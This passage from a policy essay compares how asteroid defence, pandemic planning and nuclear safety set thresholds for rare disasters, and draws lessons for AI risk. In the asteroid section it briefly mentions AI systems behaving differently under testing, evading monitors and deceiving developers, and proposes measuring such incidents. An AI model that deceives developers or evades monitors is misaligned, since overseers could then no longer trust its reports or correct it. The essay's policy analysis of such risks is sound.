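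*P* is the impact probability, *T* is the number of years until the impact, and *f* is the background frequency from the formula above. A score of 0 means the asteroid is as threatening as the background, −2 means a hundredth as threatening, and +2 means a hundred times as threatening.

On February 18, 2025, the asteroid 2024 YR4 had a 0.031 probability of hitting Earth. The possible impact was 7.84 years away and would have released an estimated 7.7 megatons of energy.

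1. The background frequency is 0.03 × 7.7^(−0.8) = 0.00586 a year.
2. Over 7.84 years, that amounts to 0.0459 expected impacts.
3. The ratio is 0.031 / 0.0459 = 0.675.
4. Its logarithm is −0.17.

The published score was −0.18, and rounding in the probability can explain the difference. That score means the asteroid was, at its peak, about two-thirds as threatening as the background, but this result depends on the old frequency formula. With Brown's estimate of one such impact in 1,000 years, the ratio would be about 4 and the score about +0.6, making the asteroid more threatening than all others of its size combined. The choice of baseline did not affect the warning, because the warning rule uses an asteroid's size and impact probability, not the background frequency.

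The Palermo scale also lets high stakes make up for a low probability, much as expected value does. Chesley and colleagues list similar scores for a 2.2-km asteroid with a one-in-67-million chance of hitting Earth in 2046 (−2.94) and a 40-metre object with a one-in-500 chance of hitting in 2030 (−2.59). This doesn't lead to Pascal's mugging, because the largest near-Earth asteroids are only a few tens of kilometres wide, so nobody can raise the claimed energy indefinitely. The score also falls the further away the impact is in time. The asteroid Eros may have a one-in-a-million chance of hitting Earth about a million years from now. That gives an expected energy of 160 megatons, about 20 times what 2024 YR4 would have released if it had hit, but a score of only −3.9.

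### What each probability triggers

SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) describes an effort to agree in advance on which threats are credible enough to need more than routine attention. SMPAG is the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, in which space agencies consider how to deflect an asteroid. The agreed thresholds are:

- IAWN issues a warning when an object larger than 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth.
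- SMPAG assesses possible space missions when an object is larger than 50 metres and has more than a 1% chance of hitting within 50 years, as the Global Challenges Foundation (2025) explains.
- Preparations on the ground, such as evacuation plans, begin at 10%, and UN-SPIDER's *Near Earth Objects* gives a horizon of 20 years.

Space missions have a lower threshold than evacuation plans, even though they cost far more, partly because the 1% rule only starts a study of the options. Missions also need an earlier start. A spacecraft takes years to build, and a small push works better the earlier it comes, whereas people can leave an area shortly before an impact.

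The agencies followed these rules in 2025. According to IAWN's *20th Steering Committee Meeting* (2025), the mission planners decided at the end of January that it was too early to act. IAWN also decided to issue its next notice if the probability passed 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view in April. Meanwhile, astronomers asked for time on larger telescopes in case they needed it. Responding to the false alarm took little more than meetings and telescope time.

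In the United States, the *Report on Near-Earth Object Impact Threat Emergency Protocols* (2021), by officials from NASA, the Department of Defense and other agencies, calls for a set procedure and timeline for assessing a threat once astronomers detect a possible impact.

### What planetary defence costs

In 1998, NASA accepted Congress's goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years, and met it a few years late. In 2005, Congress told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by the end of 2020, but astronomers had found fewer than half by 2025.

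NASA's spending on the asteroid search grew from about $4 million in 2009 to about $40 million in 2014. Its DART mission, which cost about $325 million, showed that people can change an asteroid's path. In September 2022, it crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened that asteroid's orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. NASA has also committed to launching NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope meant to find most of the undiscovered 140-metre asteroids, by June 2028, with a budget of about $1.2 billion.

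A rough calculation shows whether such a telescope is worth the money without counting future generations. Suppose half of the asteroids at least 140 metres wide are still undiscovered. On the Research Council's figures, the chance that one of them hits Earth in the next century is about one in 600. If the impact killed everyone within 50 km, the average death toll would be about 120,000, allowing for impacts in the ocean and on uninhabited land. That makes about 200 expected deaths. If NEO Surveyor helped prevent all of them, it would cost about $6 million per life saved. US agencies routinely accept safety rules that cost more than $10 million per life saved, so the telescope would be worth the money by that standard, though not by a huge margin. If it helped prevent only half of the deaths, it would be borderline.

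The spending also comes in stages. NASA funds a permanent search because of the long-run frequency of impacts, and it has tested deflection once, on a harmless target. Nobody builds a spacecraft to deflect a particular asteroid, or evacuates a country, until observations identify a real threat.

### What AI policy lacks, and what it could copy

An asteroid's orbit follows well-tested physical laws and is the same whether or not anyone is watching, whereas an AI system may behave differently when it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that AI also has no equivalent of the lunar craters, which record past impacts. Because people build AI systems, forecasting an AI catastrophe partly means forecasting how companies and governments will respond to the danger.

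The biggest difference from AI is that asteroid estimates converge. Centres in the United States and Europe separately calculated the probability that 2024 YR4 would hit Earth and compared their results, and two months of observations settled the question. In the 2023 debate on AI, the worried group's and the sceptics' estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe were still far apart after eight weeks of argument. Asteroid planners can wait because they know roughly when better observations will come, but nobody has identified an observation that would settle the question for AI.

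A low probability of AI catastrophe does not by itself justify inaction. The sceptics' 0.12% by 2100 is about 0.0015% a year. That is roughly ten times the Research Council's frequency for a 1-km asteroid impact, which could cause a global catastrophe and which governments already pay to guard against. The asteroid figure rests on much better evidence, so the comparison supports research and monitoring more than it supports expensive restrictions.

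The mission-planning rule, with its threshold of 1% within 50 years, leads to a similar conclusion. LEAP's median expert gave a 2% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, which would pass the threshold, while the sceptics' estimate would not. Governments would then have to study their options, but would not have to halt development. But 1% would be a poor cut-off for a threat to everyone alive, because the rule uses the same figure for a 50-metre asteroid and a 10-km one. No government would ignore a 0.5% chance of the larger impact, which would mean 40 million expected deaths if it killed everyone.

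AI policy could copy the way these institutions work even without reliable probabilities. Space agencies agreed on their thresholds before any particular asteroid was in question, and they have no product whose sales a warning would hurt. AI companies, which do have products to sell, mostly write their own thresholds. IAWN assesses the threat and SMPAG considers the response, so the people who calculate the probability do not also have to defend a mission. For AI, an independent body might publish a few measurements, such as how often models evade their monitors in tests, and state in advance which results would trigger which responses. It could also announce when a concern has passed, as IAWN did for an asteroid in February 2025.

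Responding in stages works only if the evidence arrives in time. If the estimated chance of 2024 YR4 hitting Earth had still been 3% when the asteroid faded from view in spring 2025, astronomers might have learned little more until June 2028, four and a half years before the possible impact. Space agencies would have had to either start work on a spacecraft they would probably never need, or wait and risk being too late. Governments would face the same choice with AI if the clearest warning signs appeared only once systems were improving themselves quickly.

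## How does pandemic planning act on uncertain probabilities?

Pandemic planners use rough frequencies and agreed scenarios because nobody can predict the next pandemic as precisely as astronomers predict an orbit. Estimates of the annual probability of a pandemic about as deadly as COVID-19 range from 1% to 4%, which is high enough to justify expensive preparations. Governments have still overreacted to an outbreak that did not spread widely, as the United States did in 1976, and neglected a danger they acknowledged, as many did before 2020.

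### Four centuries of epidemics

Historical records allow a rough estimate of how often severe epidemics occur. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) compiled a list of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They left later epidemics out of this analysis because vaccines and modern treatments had cut many of them short. For the 182 epidemics with a known death toll and duration, they calculated the intensity, meaning deaths per thousand people in the world per year. The records suggest that the other 213 were small. The 1918 flu scored 5.7, and COVID-19 scored 0.33 based on deaths recorded by mid-2021.

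Their method separates two questions. The long record shows how common severe epidemics are compared with mild ones, a pattern that they found had stayed stable for centuries. The most recent 20 years show how often new epidemics start, which has varied a great deal. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, used a corrected version of the method, which comes to:

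annual probability = 0.35 × 0.38 × (1 + 1.41 × (*i* − 0.001) / 0.0113)^(−1/1.41)

Here *i* is the intensity. New epidemics appeared in 7 of the 20 recent years (0.35), and an estimated 38% of past epidemics killed at least one person per million a year. The last factor is the share of those epidemics that reached intensity *i*. For COVID-19's intensity of 0.33, the formula gives a probability of just under 1% a year, or about once in 105 years.

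The original paper had estimated that the same event would occur once in 59 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 55 to 64 years. *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), published two years later, gives an estimate far outside that interval. The original interval allowed for errors of up to 50% in the historical death counts but not for mistakes elsewhere in the calculation.

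Other researchers estimate the probability of a pandemic by simulating outbreaks on a computer. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023) estimated a 2% to 3% chance each year of a pandemic with COVID-19's death toll in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*. The Center for Global Development, which published their work, also estimates a 4.2% chance each year of a respiratory pandemic that kills about 10 million people. A US government working draft, the *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), covered influenza pandemics of every severity.

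| Source | Event | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Marani and colleagues, as first published | At least COVID-19's intensity | 1.7% |
| Glennerster and colleagues, corrected method | The same | About 1% |
| Madhav and colleagues | COVID-19's death toll | 2% to 3% |
| Center for Global Development | Respiratory pandemic with about 10 million deaths | 4.2% |
| *Strategic National Risk Assessment* | Any influenza pandemic, even a mild one | 3.3% (range 1.7% to 10%) |
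| Marani and colleagues, as first published | At least the 1918 flu's intensity | 0.25% |

The estimates for a COVID-scale pandemic differ by a factor of about four, while the two sides' estimates of existential catastrophe in the 2023 debate on AI differed by a factor of about 170. But the pandemic figures cover only natural outbreaks, not any started with a weapon designed with AI's help. The rate can also change. Marani and colleagues found that the yearly chance of a pandemic like that of 1918 had varied between 0.27% and 1.9% over the centuries, and warned that environmental change could triple today's rate within decades.

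The worst pandemics raise a problem that resembles Pascal's mugging. Under the formula, an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times less likely, so expected deaths depend heavily on disasters worse than any in the data. Glennerster and colleagues therefore cap the intensity at 17.8 deaths per thousand people a year, the highest credible figure for the 1918 flu. With the cap, the formula implies about 250,000 expected deaths a year, compared with about 860,000 if the curve extends to human extinction. Pandemics can exceed the cap, as the Black Death did when it killed about 30% of Europe's population, but the cap keeps most of the expected loss from coming from a part of the curve that no observation supports.

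### The reasonable worst case

British officials handle the same problem by planning for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event after setting aside highly unlikely extremes. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the current edition of their public list, came out on July 14 and places each risk in one of five likelihood bands: below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and above 25%. The bands cover the next five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for attacks, because those threats change faster.

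The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) puts a pandemic in the 5% to 25% band and gives it the top score for impact. That is between 1% and 5.6% a year, which fits the estimates above for a COVID-scale event. But the scenario is much worse than COVID-19. In the Cabinet Office's *Pandemic* entry, half the population falls ill, 2.5% of those people die, and nothing the government or the public does slows the spread. Up to 840,000 people in the UK would die. Even spread over two years, this is slightly more intense than the 1918 flu was worldwide, and Marani and colleagues' original figures would give a pandemic that bad only about a 1% chance in five years. Officials may in effect have scored the chance of a serious pandemic and attached it to a nearly worst-case one. If so, multiplying that chance by the scenario's death toll would overstate the expected deaths.

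The bands also don't distinguish between risks at either extreme. A one-in-a-thousand risk and a one-in-a-billion risk both score 1. In the companion *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) from the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), the top score for deaths starts at 5,001, so 6,000 deaths count the same as 840,000. A mugger would therefore gain nothing by raising his threat beyond 5,001 deaths, but a planner who looked only at the scores could not tell a bad epidemic from one that destroyed the country.

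The two documents also differ on "Disease X", the World Health Organization's name for a future pandemic from an unknown pathogen. The register's guide puts it in the 5% to 25% band. UKHSA considered its own, very similar method unsuitable for an entirely hypothetical threat, and expects such a disease to resemble one of the scenarios it does describe. The guide lists AI's evolving impact, along with climate change, among "chronic" risks, which officials assess by another method.

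### The swine flu decision of 1976

In January 1976, flu spread among recruits at Fort Dix, a US Army post in New Jersey with about 19,000 people. The discovery of an H1N1 virus there raised fears of a pandemic like that of 1918 (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006, *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*). Scientists thought the virus descended from the 1918 strain and had survived in pigs. About 200 men caught it, according to *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, by the scientist who then headed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. One or two died, and the illness was otherwise mostly mild.

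The argument for alarm was that the virus had passed between people, few young people had any immunity, and the 1918 flu had killed an estimated 546,000 Americans (*Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*). Some experts also believed that pandemics came in cycles. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) reports that the virologist Edwin Kilbourne had just written in the *New York Times* that they come every 11 years. But nobody had found the virus spreading anywhere else.

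In March, David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended vaccinating the whole country. President Gerald Ford announced the programme on March 24, and Congress provided $135 million. Two Harvard scholars, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, later reviewed the decision for the government in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). The expert advisers told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%. They had called a pandemic possible but had not given Ford a number. The warning grew stronger as it passed to more senior officials, and the health secretary wrote to the White House budget office that, on current projections, the virus would kill a million Americans that year.

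Vaccination began in October and reached about 43 million people, roughly a fifth of the population. By December, doctors had noticed that some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis from which most patients recover. The government suspended the programme on December 16, and the pandemic never came. Schonberger and colleagues (1979), in *Guillain-Barré Syndrome Following Vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program*, counted 532 cases among vaccinated people. Because some would have happened anyway, they estimated the excess at slightly less than one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or about 400 in all.

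The original worry was still not Pascalian. The 1918 flu killed about one American in 190. If a vaccine worked perfectly and had to be given in advance, it would on average prevent more deaths than it caused cases of paralysis whenever the chance of an equally deadly pandemic was above about 0.2%. The lowest estimate from an adviser was 2%, ten times that threshold, although a pandemic in 1976 might have been less deadly than the one in 1918.

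The government could have made the vaccine, stored it, and waited for a second outbreak before vaccinating anyone. Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the CDC's advisory committee, asked what evidence would justify moving from stockpiling to vaccination, and his colleagues never settled on an answer. Supporters of immediate vaccination feared that the virus would cross the country faster than clinics could work, and the pace of vaccination that autumn gives their fear some support. Decades later, Kilbourne still defended his position, writing in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* that he had relied on what science could offer in an unprecedented situation.

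Neustadt and Fineberg criticized officials for deciding more than they had to in March, and for treating uncertainty in a way that gave them no occasion to reconsider. They wanted decision makers to name in advance the findings that would change their minds. For example, officials might have agreed to store the vaccine if the southern hemisphere's winter passed without an outbreak. There was no outbreak that winter, but the programme went ahead. Asteroid agencies do set such conditions in advance, which is why they could withdraw their 2025 warning without embarrassment.

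### A known danger and a cheap defence

In September 2019, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent panel set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned that governments were badly underprepared for a pandemic. According to The Week's *A world at risk*, the panel estimated that one could cost $3 trillion, or up to 4.8% of gross domestic product. COVID-19 appeared about three months later.

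British planners had long ranked a pandemic among the most serious risks to the country. They based their scenario on a flu-like illness, expecting a plan for flu to largely work for other respiratory diseases. In the foreword to the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025), the minister responsible admitted that the country "was not as prepared as it should have been". In 2019, governments had a well-supported estimate of how often pandemics occur, but that was not enough to make them act. They lacked the immediate evidence that officials had in 1976, when soldiers at an army base fell ill with a virus related to the 1918 strain.

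Preparing in advance would probably have been worth much more than it cost. Glennerster and colleagues estimated the value of having enough vaccine factories and supplies in place before a pandemic starts to vaccinate 70% of the world within six months. The programme would cost $60 billion at first and $5 billion a year afterwards. Compared with waiting for a pandemic before investing, its expected net gain would be more than $500 billion in present value, which gives less weight to gains further in the future.

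That result depends on several assumptions:

- A pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 has about a 1% chance each year, and none is worse than the 1918 flu.
- Each death counts as a loss of $1.3 million, a worldwide average. Lost output and lost schooling come on top.
- Future gains and costs shrink by 4% for each year of delay.
- Some vaccines fail, and many people may refuse them.

At a 4% discount rate, $5 billion a year forever is worth $125 billion today, so the whole programme costs about $185 billion. If its benefits are proportional to the frequency of pandemics, it would stop paying for itself once pandemics were about a quarter as common as the model assumes. The case for the factories therefore depends on getting the frequency roughly right, whereas a Pascalian argument would still hold after a thousandfold cut in the probability.

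Companies have little reason to build vaccine capacity before a pandemic, because they earn far less from speed than society gains from it. Three months' earlier access to 1.5 billion courses of COVID-19 vaccine a year would have been worth $1.3 trillion, more than the companies' entire revenue from those vaccines. Countries also have a reason to let others pay, because one country's early investment leaves more capacity for the rest when a pandemic comes. Even so, Glennerster and colleagues calculated that the United States would gain $61 billion by acting alone.

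### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

The closest parallel to AI is the dispute over gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen to learn what would make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. As with AI, people create the hazard on purpose, for its benefits, and the leading experts often do the work themselves. By 2011, laboratories in the Netherlands and the United States had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In 2013, 22 virologists proposed similar work on another bird flu, H7N9. Klotz and Sylvester (2014) criticized this plan in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* for the lack of any international rules.

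In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk that an accidental laboratory infection would start a pandemic. High-containment laboratories had recorded about two such infections per 1,000 laboratory-years, and Lipsitch and Inglesby gave each one a 5% to 60% chance of starting a pandemic. Multiplying the two figures gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year, with a possible toll of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths. *Gain-of-Function Research* quotes a summary that puts the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year, but the lower end should be 200 if the lowest probability is multiplied by the lowest toll.

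Ron Fouchier, who had led the Dutch ferret experiments, used the same data but allowed for his laboratory's special precautions. He concluded that the laboratory would cause a pandemic once in 33 billion years. His estimate of the risk is 3 million to 33 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's.

A figure that low is hard to believe because it leaves out model error, the possibility that the calculation is wrong. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier made a serious mistake and that, if he did, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure is right. The risk is then at least 1 in 10 million a year, about 3,300 times what he calculated. That might still be acceptable for one laboratory, but *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts 14 doing this kind of bird flu work as of 2017. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, the 14 together would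 have a 0.14% to 1.4% chance of starting a pandemic each year, and the upper end exceeds the 1% natural rate for a COVID-scale pandemic.

Good accident records did not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagreed mainly about how well precautions work and what happens after an accident. This is discouraging for AI, because even if California's incident reports eventually show how often models deceive their developers, experts who accept the same count could still differ by a factor of a million on how often such an incident would end in catastrophe.

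In October 2014, the White House paused federal funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits, as two Gryphon staff recount in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017). According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon's work suggested a yearly chance of 0.002% to 0.1% that an accident in American research of this kind would cause a pandemic. Adding deliberate misuse and research abroad raises the range to between 0.016% and 0.8%. The top of each range is fifty times the bottom, but the estimates of Fouchier and his critics are much further apart.

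The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and reviewed risky proposals case by case. A stricter policy was due to start on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order that gave his science office 120 days to revise or replace that policy and told agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. NIH stopped considering new grants for such work two days after the order, Reason (2025) reported. The replacement policy took 441 days instead of the 120 the order allowed.

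The science office approved the US government's policy on high-risk life sciences research on July 20, 2026. The policy bans federal funding for research with "the highest societal risks without commensurate benefits", according to a summary by the health department's preparedness office (ASPR, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). Researchers, institutions and funders must each attest that a project is allowed, and an independent body will review potentially dangerous work. Cobb (2026) notes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that reviewers will consider an experiment's possible consequences, whereas earlier rules relied on a short list of pathogens. One critic quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) asked what gap another committee would fill and who would choose its members.

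After twelve years of argument, the policy still depends on a judgment expressed in words rather than numbers. Reviewers can make that judgment less arbitrary without agreeing on a probability. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) took a rule from the Nuremberg Code, the standard for medical experiments written after the Nazi doctors' trial. Under this rule, an experiment that endangers lives must offer benefits that outweigh the risk and that no safer method could provide. Reviewers can ask whether a safer experiment would answer the same question even if they cannot say whether the danger is one in 1,000 or one in a billion. An AI regulator could likewise ask whether a narrower system that cannot improve itself would find the same medicines. The test is less useful when the safer method would deliver only part of the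 benefit, because someone then has to decide how much risk the rest is worth.

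## How do nuclear safety and nuclear weapons policy treat rare disasters?

Engineers who design nuclear reactors and weapons work to numerical targets for rare disasters, some as low as one in a billion. They can't observe a probability that small, so they calculate it from the failure rates of parts. Governments, by contrast, rely on deterrence to prevent nuclear war. They discourage an attack by threatening retaliation, and they seldom estimate how likely deterrence is to fail.

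### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

The fuel in a nuclear reactor stays hot after the reactor shuts down, and the core can melt if cooling stops. Very few cores have melted, so engineers use probabilistic risk assessment. They split a meltdown into smaller failures that happen often enough for them to count. An event tree begins with a mishap and follows what happens as each safeguard works or fails. A fault tree starts from the failure of a safeguard and traces the faults that could cause it.

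Suppose a reactor loses grid power once every ten years. It has two diesel generators, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing to start. Both draw on the same fuel tank, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of holding contaminated fuel. If neither generator runs, a steam-driven pump can cool the core until power returns, but the pump fails one time in ten.

1. In the fault tree, the chance that both generators fail separately is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000.
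2. Bad fuel would stop both at once, with a chance of 1 in 1,000. Adding the two gives about 11 in 10,000.
3. The event tree multiplies the stages: 1/10 × 11/10,000 × 1/10. The core melts with a probability of 11 in a million a year, or about once in 91,000 years.

An analyst who overlooked the shared tank would estimate the risk at one in a million a year, an eleventh of the correct figure. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single fault, such as the bad fuel, disables several safeguards together.

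The first large study of this kind began when the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineering professor at MIT. A modern reactor had thousands of safety components to consider (Wellock 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 for each year a reactor runs. Its executive summary also compared the risk from 100 reactors together with the risk from meteorites, and gave both about a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing 1,000 people or more. The comparison counted only early deaths, not later cancers.

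A 1976 review, *Reactor safety study (wash-1400)*, found several parts of the study deficient or based on unjustified assumptions. In 1978 a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated its margins of error, and that nobody could tell whether its estimates were too high or too low. In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television interview, Lewis said that the executive summary misrepresented the study, but that his panel had recommended much wider use of the study's method to find reactors' real weaknesses.

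EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, also defended the numbers. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that they were probably too pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

### What three accidents revealed

In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk. The accident therefore made the team's method look better, regardless of what it implied about their estimate of 1 in 20,000.

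At Chernobyl in 1986, operators disabled safety systems to run a test on a Soviet reactor whose design made it prone to surges in power. A fault tree that assumes people follow the rules would miss this path to an accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has similarly complained that risk assessments for American plants assume far fewer mistakes by workers than operating experience shows.

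At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the grid connection, the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators and some of the batteries, and three cores melted. In the earlier example, a flood that comes once in 10,000 years and disables the grid, both generators and the pump would contribute 100 in a million a year, about nine times as much as everything else in the tree. An assessment that gets every listed failure rate right can still be badly wrong if it leaves out one such cause.

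The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At the 1975 estimate of 1 accident in 20,000 reactor-years, one accident would be the average, and the chance of three or more would be about 8%. At 1 in 10,000, the chance of three or more would be about 32%. So the accident record suggests that the 1975 estimate was too low for the world's reactors, though Rasmussen's team had studied only two American plants. The record is much weaker evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000.

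### The American safety goals

After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tried to define how safe a reactor should be. It proposed safety goals in 1982 and adopted a final policy in August 1986. For people living near a plant, reactor accidents should raise the existing risk of accidental death by no more than 0.1%, and reactors should raise the existing risk of dying from cancer by no more than the same percentage. In a lecture at MIT, Kadak (2008) listed the yearly risk of dying from cancer as 200 in 100,000, so the second goal allows an extra 2 in a million a year.

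Because regulators cannot easily measure such small effects on health, they also use two subsidiary goals. A reactor's core should be damaged less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large early release of radioactivity should be about ten times rarer. If each of America's 94 or so reactors only just met the first goal, the chance of core damage somewhere in the country would be about 0.9% a year, or 9% over a decade. Regulators can tolerate that because a containment building should hold in most of the radioactivity, as it did at Three Mile Island.

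These figures have less legal force than they seem to. Under the commission's policy they are "goals" and not limits, according to a later Nuclear Regulatory Commission decision. Staff were supposed to use them when writing general regulations, not when deciding whether to license a particular plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1997) also acknowledged that its staff had not stated how confident they were that a plant met a goal. Plant operators mostly have to follow concrete rules about equipment and procedures, and regulators use the probabilities to help decide which rules are worth having. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a similar division of labour for AI.

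### One in a billion per weapon

The limits on nuclear weapons are stricter. Early American bombs were fairly safe in a crash because crews kept the nuclear material separate until shortly before use. In the late 1950s, designers began sealing it inside, which made weapons quicker to use but left switches and sensors as the main protection against an accidental explosion.

In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Sandia engineer Jason Weaver describes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* how the breakup and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb. A single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion, and crews had sometimes flown with that kind of switch accidentally turned on.

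Officials had already tried to decide what risk the public would accept. A 1950s Defense Department study assumed that people would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended a maximum annual probability of 1 in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 for atomic bombs. By the late 1960s, different agencies were using figures that couldn't be compared. Some gave the chance of an explosion once an accident had happened, while others included the chance of the accident. It was also unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or all of them, and whether it covered a year or a lifetime. Estimates of p(doom) today are unclear in the same way about what they measure.

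Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official, settled the definitions in March 1968, two months after a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed in Greenland and scattered radioactive material. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order approved on August 5, keeps essentially the same limits for new and refurbished designs:

- In normal conditions, the chance of a premature nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.
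- In an accident, it must not exceed one in a million.
- If the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash, the chance of a nuclear yield above 4 pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

The American stockpile has about 3,700 warheads, so the first limit would allow roughly a 1 in 270,000 chance that any of them would ever explode prematurely in normal conditions.

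### How engineers argue that a weapon complies

No accident record could show that a weapon meets these limits. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) reports 32 US nuclear weapon accidents, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. Even if every accident had involved a complete weapon, this record would only show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of an explosion per accident is below about 9%, which is 90,000 times the limit.

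Testing parts does not solve the problem either. To show with 95% confidence that a switch fails less than once in a million tries, engineers would need about 3 million tests without a failure. Wolfgang estimates fewer, tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, but that is still more than anyone would make for the weapons. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes only about 3,000 tests.

Engineers therefore combine several safeguards of the second kind. In Wolfgang's example, an arming signal must pass three switches, each with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting it through by mistake. Multiplying these gives at most a one in a billion chance that the signal passes all three by mistake in normal conditions. If an accident destroys the first switch, the other two still keep the chance to at most one in a million.

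The multiplication works only if the switches fail independently, and a fire could melt both remaining switches. Designers therefore add a weak link, a part that the weapon needs in order to explode but that heat destroys before the switches fail. Wolfgang compares the switches to steel padlocks and the weak link to an ice cream bar, which melts before the locks soften. Designers also make the switches respond only to a complex signal that is very unlikely to occur by chance, and they surround the critical parts with barriers against stray electricity.

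This argument is better than simply multiplying failure probabilities because it relies on known physical properties, such as melting points, and covers many unforeseen accidents. It still assumes that the switches fail independently. Suppose 1% of one switch's failures come from a cause that also disables the other. The chance that both fail is then at least 1 in 100,000, ten times the limit, even though each switch has passed its own test. When Sandia's engineers began burning and crushing components in the late 1960s, they found that circuit boards melted and connected parts that were supposed to stay separate. Weaver reports that the results shocked even the safety specialists.

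In addition to the numbers, the 2026 order requires staff who handle a weapon to have two independent measures, each able to stop an accidental explosion, for every credible sequence of events that could lead to one. Staff can check whether they meet this requirement without agreeing on a probability. The order also acknowledges that nobody can absolutely guarantee prevention.

Safety also competed with other goals. The army resisted additional switches because each one might stop a weapon from working when ordered, and retrofits were expensive. In 1990, more than twenty years after the engineers proposed the new design, only half the stockpile had it. The limits also don't cover the risk of people using weapons deliberately or by mistake. Rowan notes in *A Perfect Record* that nobody has ever launched a nuclear weapon by accident or without authority, but thinks some risk will always remain.

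### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Before building the first atomic bomb, physicists considered whether it might kill everyone. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If this fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, the reaction might spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the theoretical work, travelled to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, about the possibility.

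The physicist Hans Bethe rejected the idea that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. He said in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute", according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin later examined the idea in LA-602, a report dated 1946, a year after the first test. A fire spreads only if it produces heat faster than it loses heat. The three found that even under very generous assumptions about the temperature, the air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it.

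In Teller's later account, quoted in Time's *The Work of Many Men*, Konopinski "proved" that not even a hydrogen bomb could ignite the air or the ocean. LA-602 was more cautious and called for further work because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

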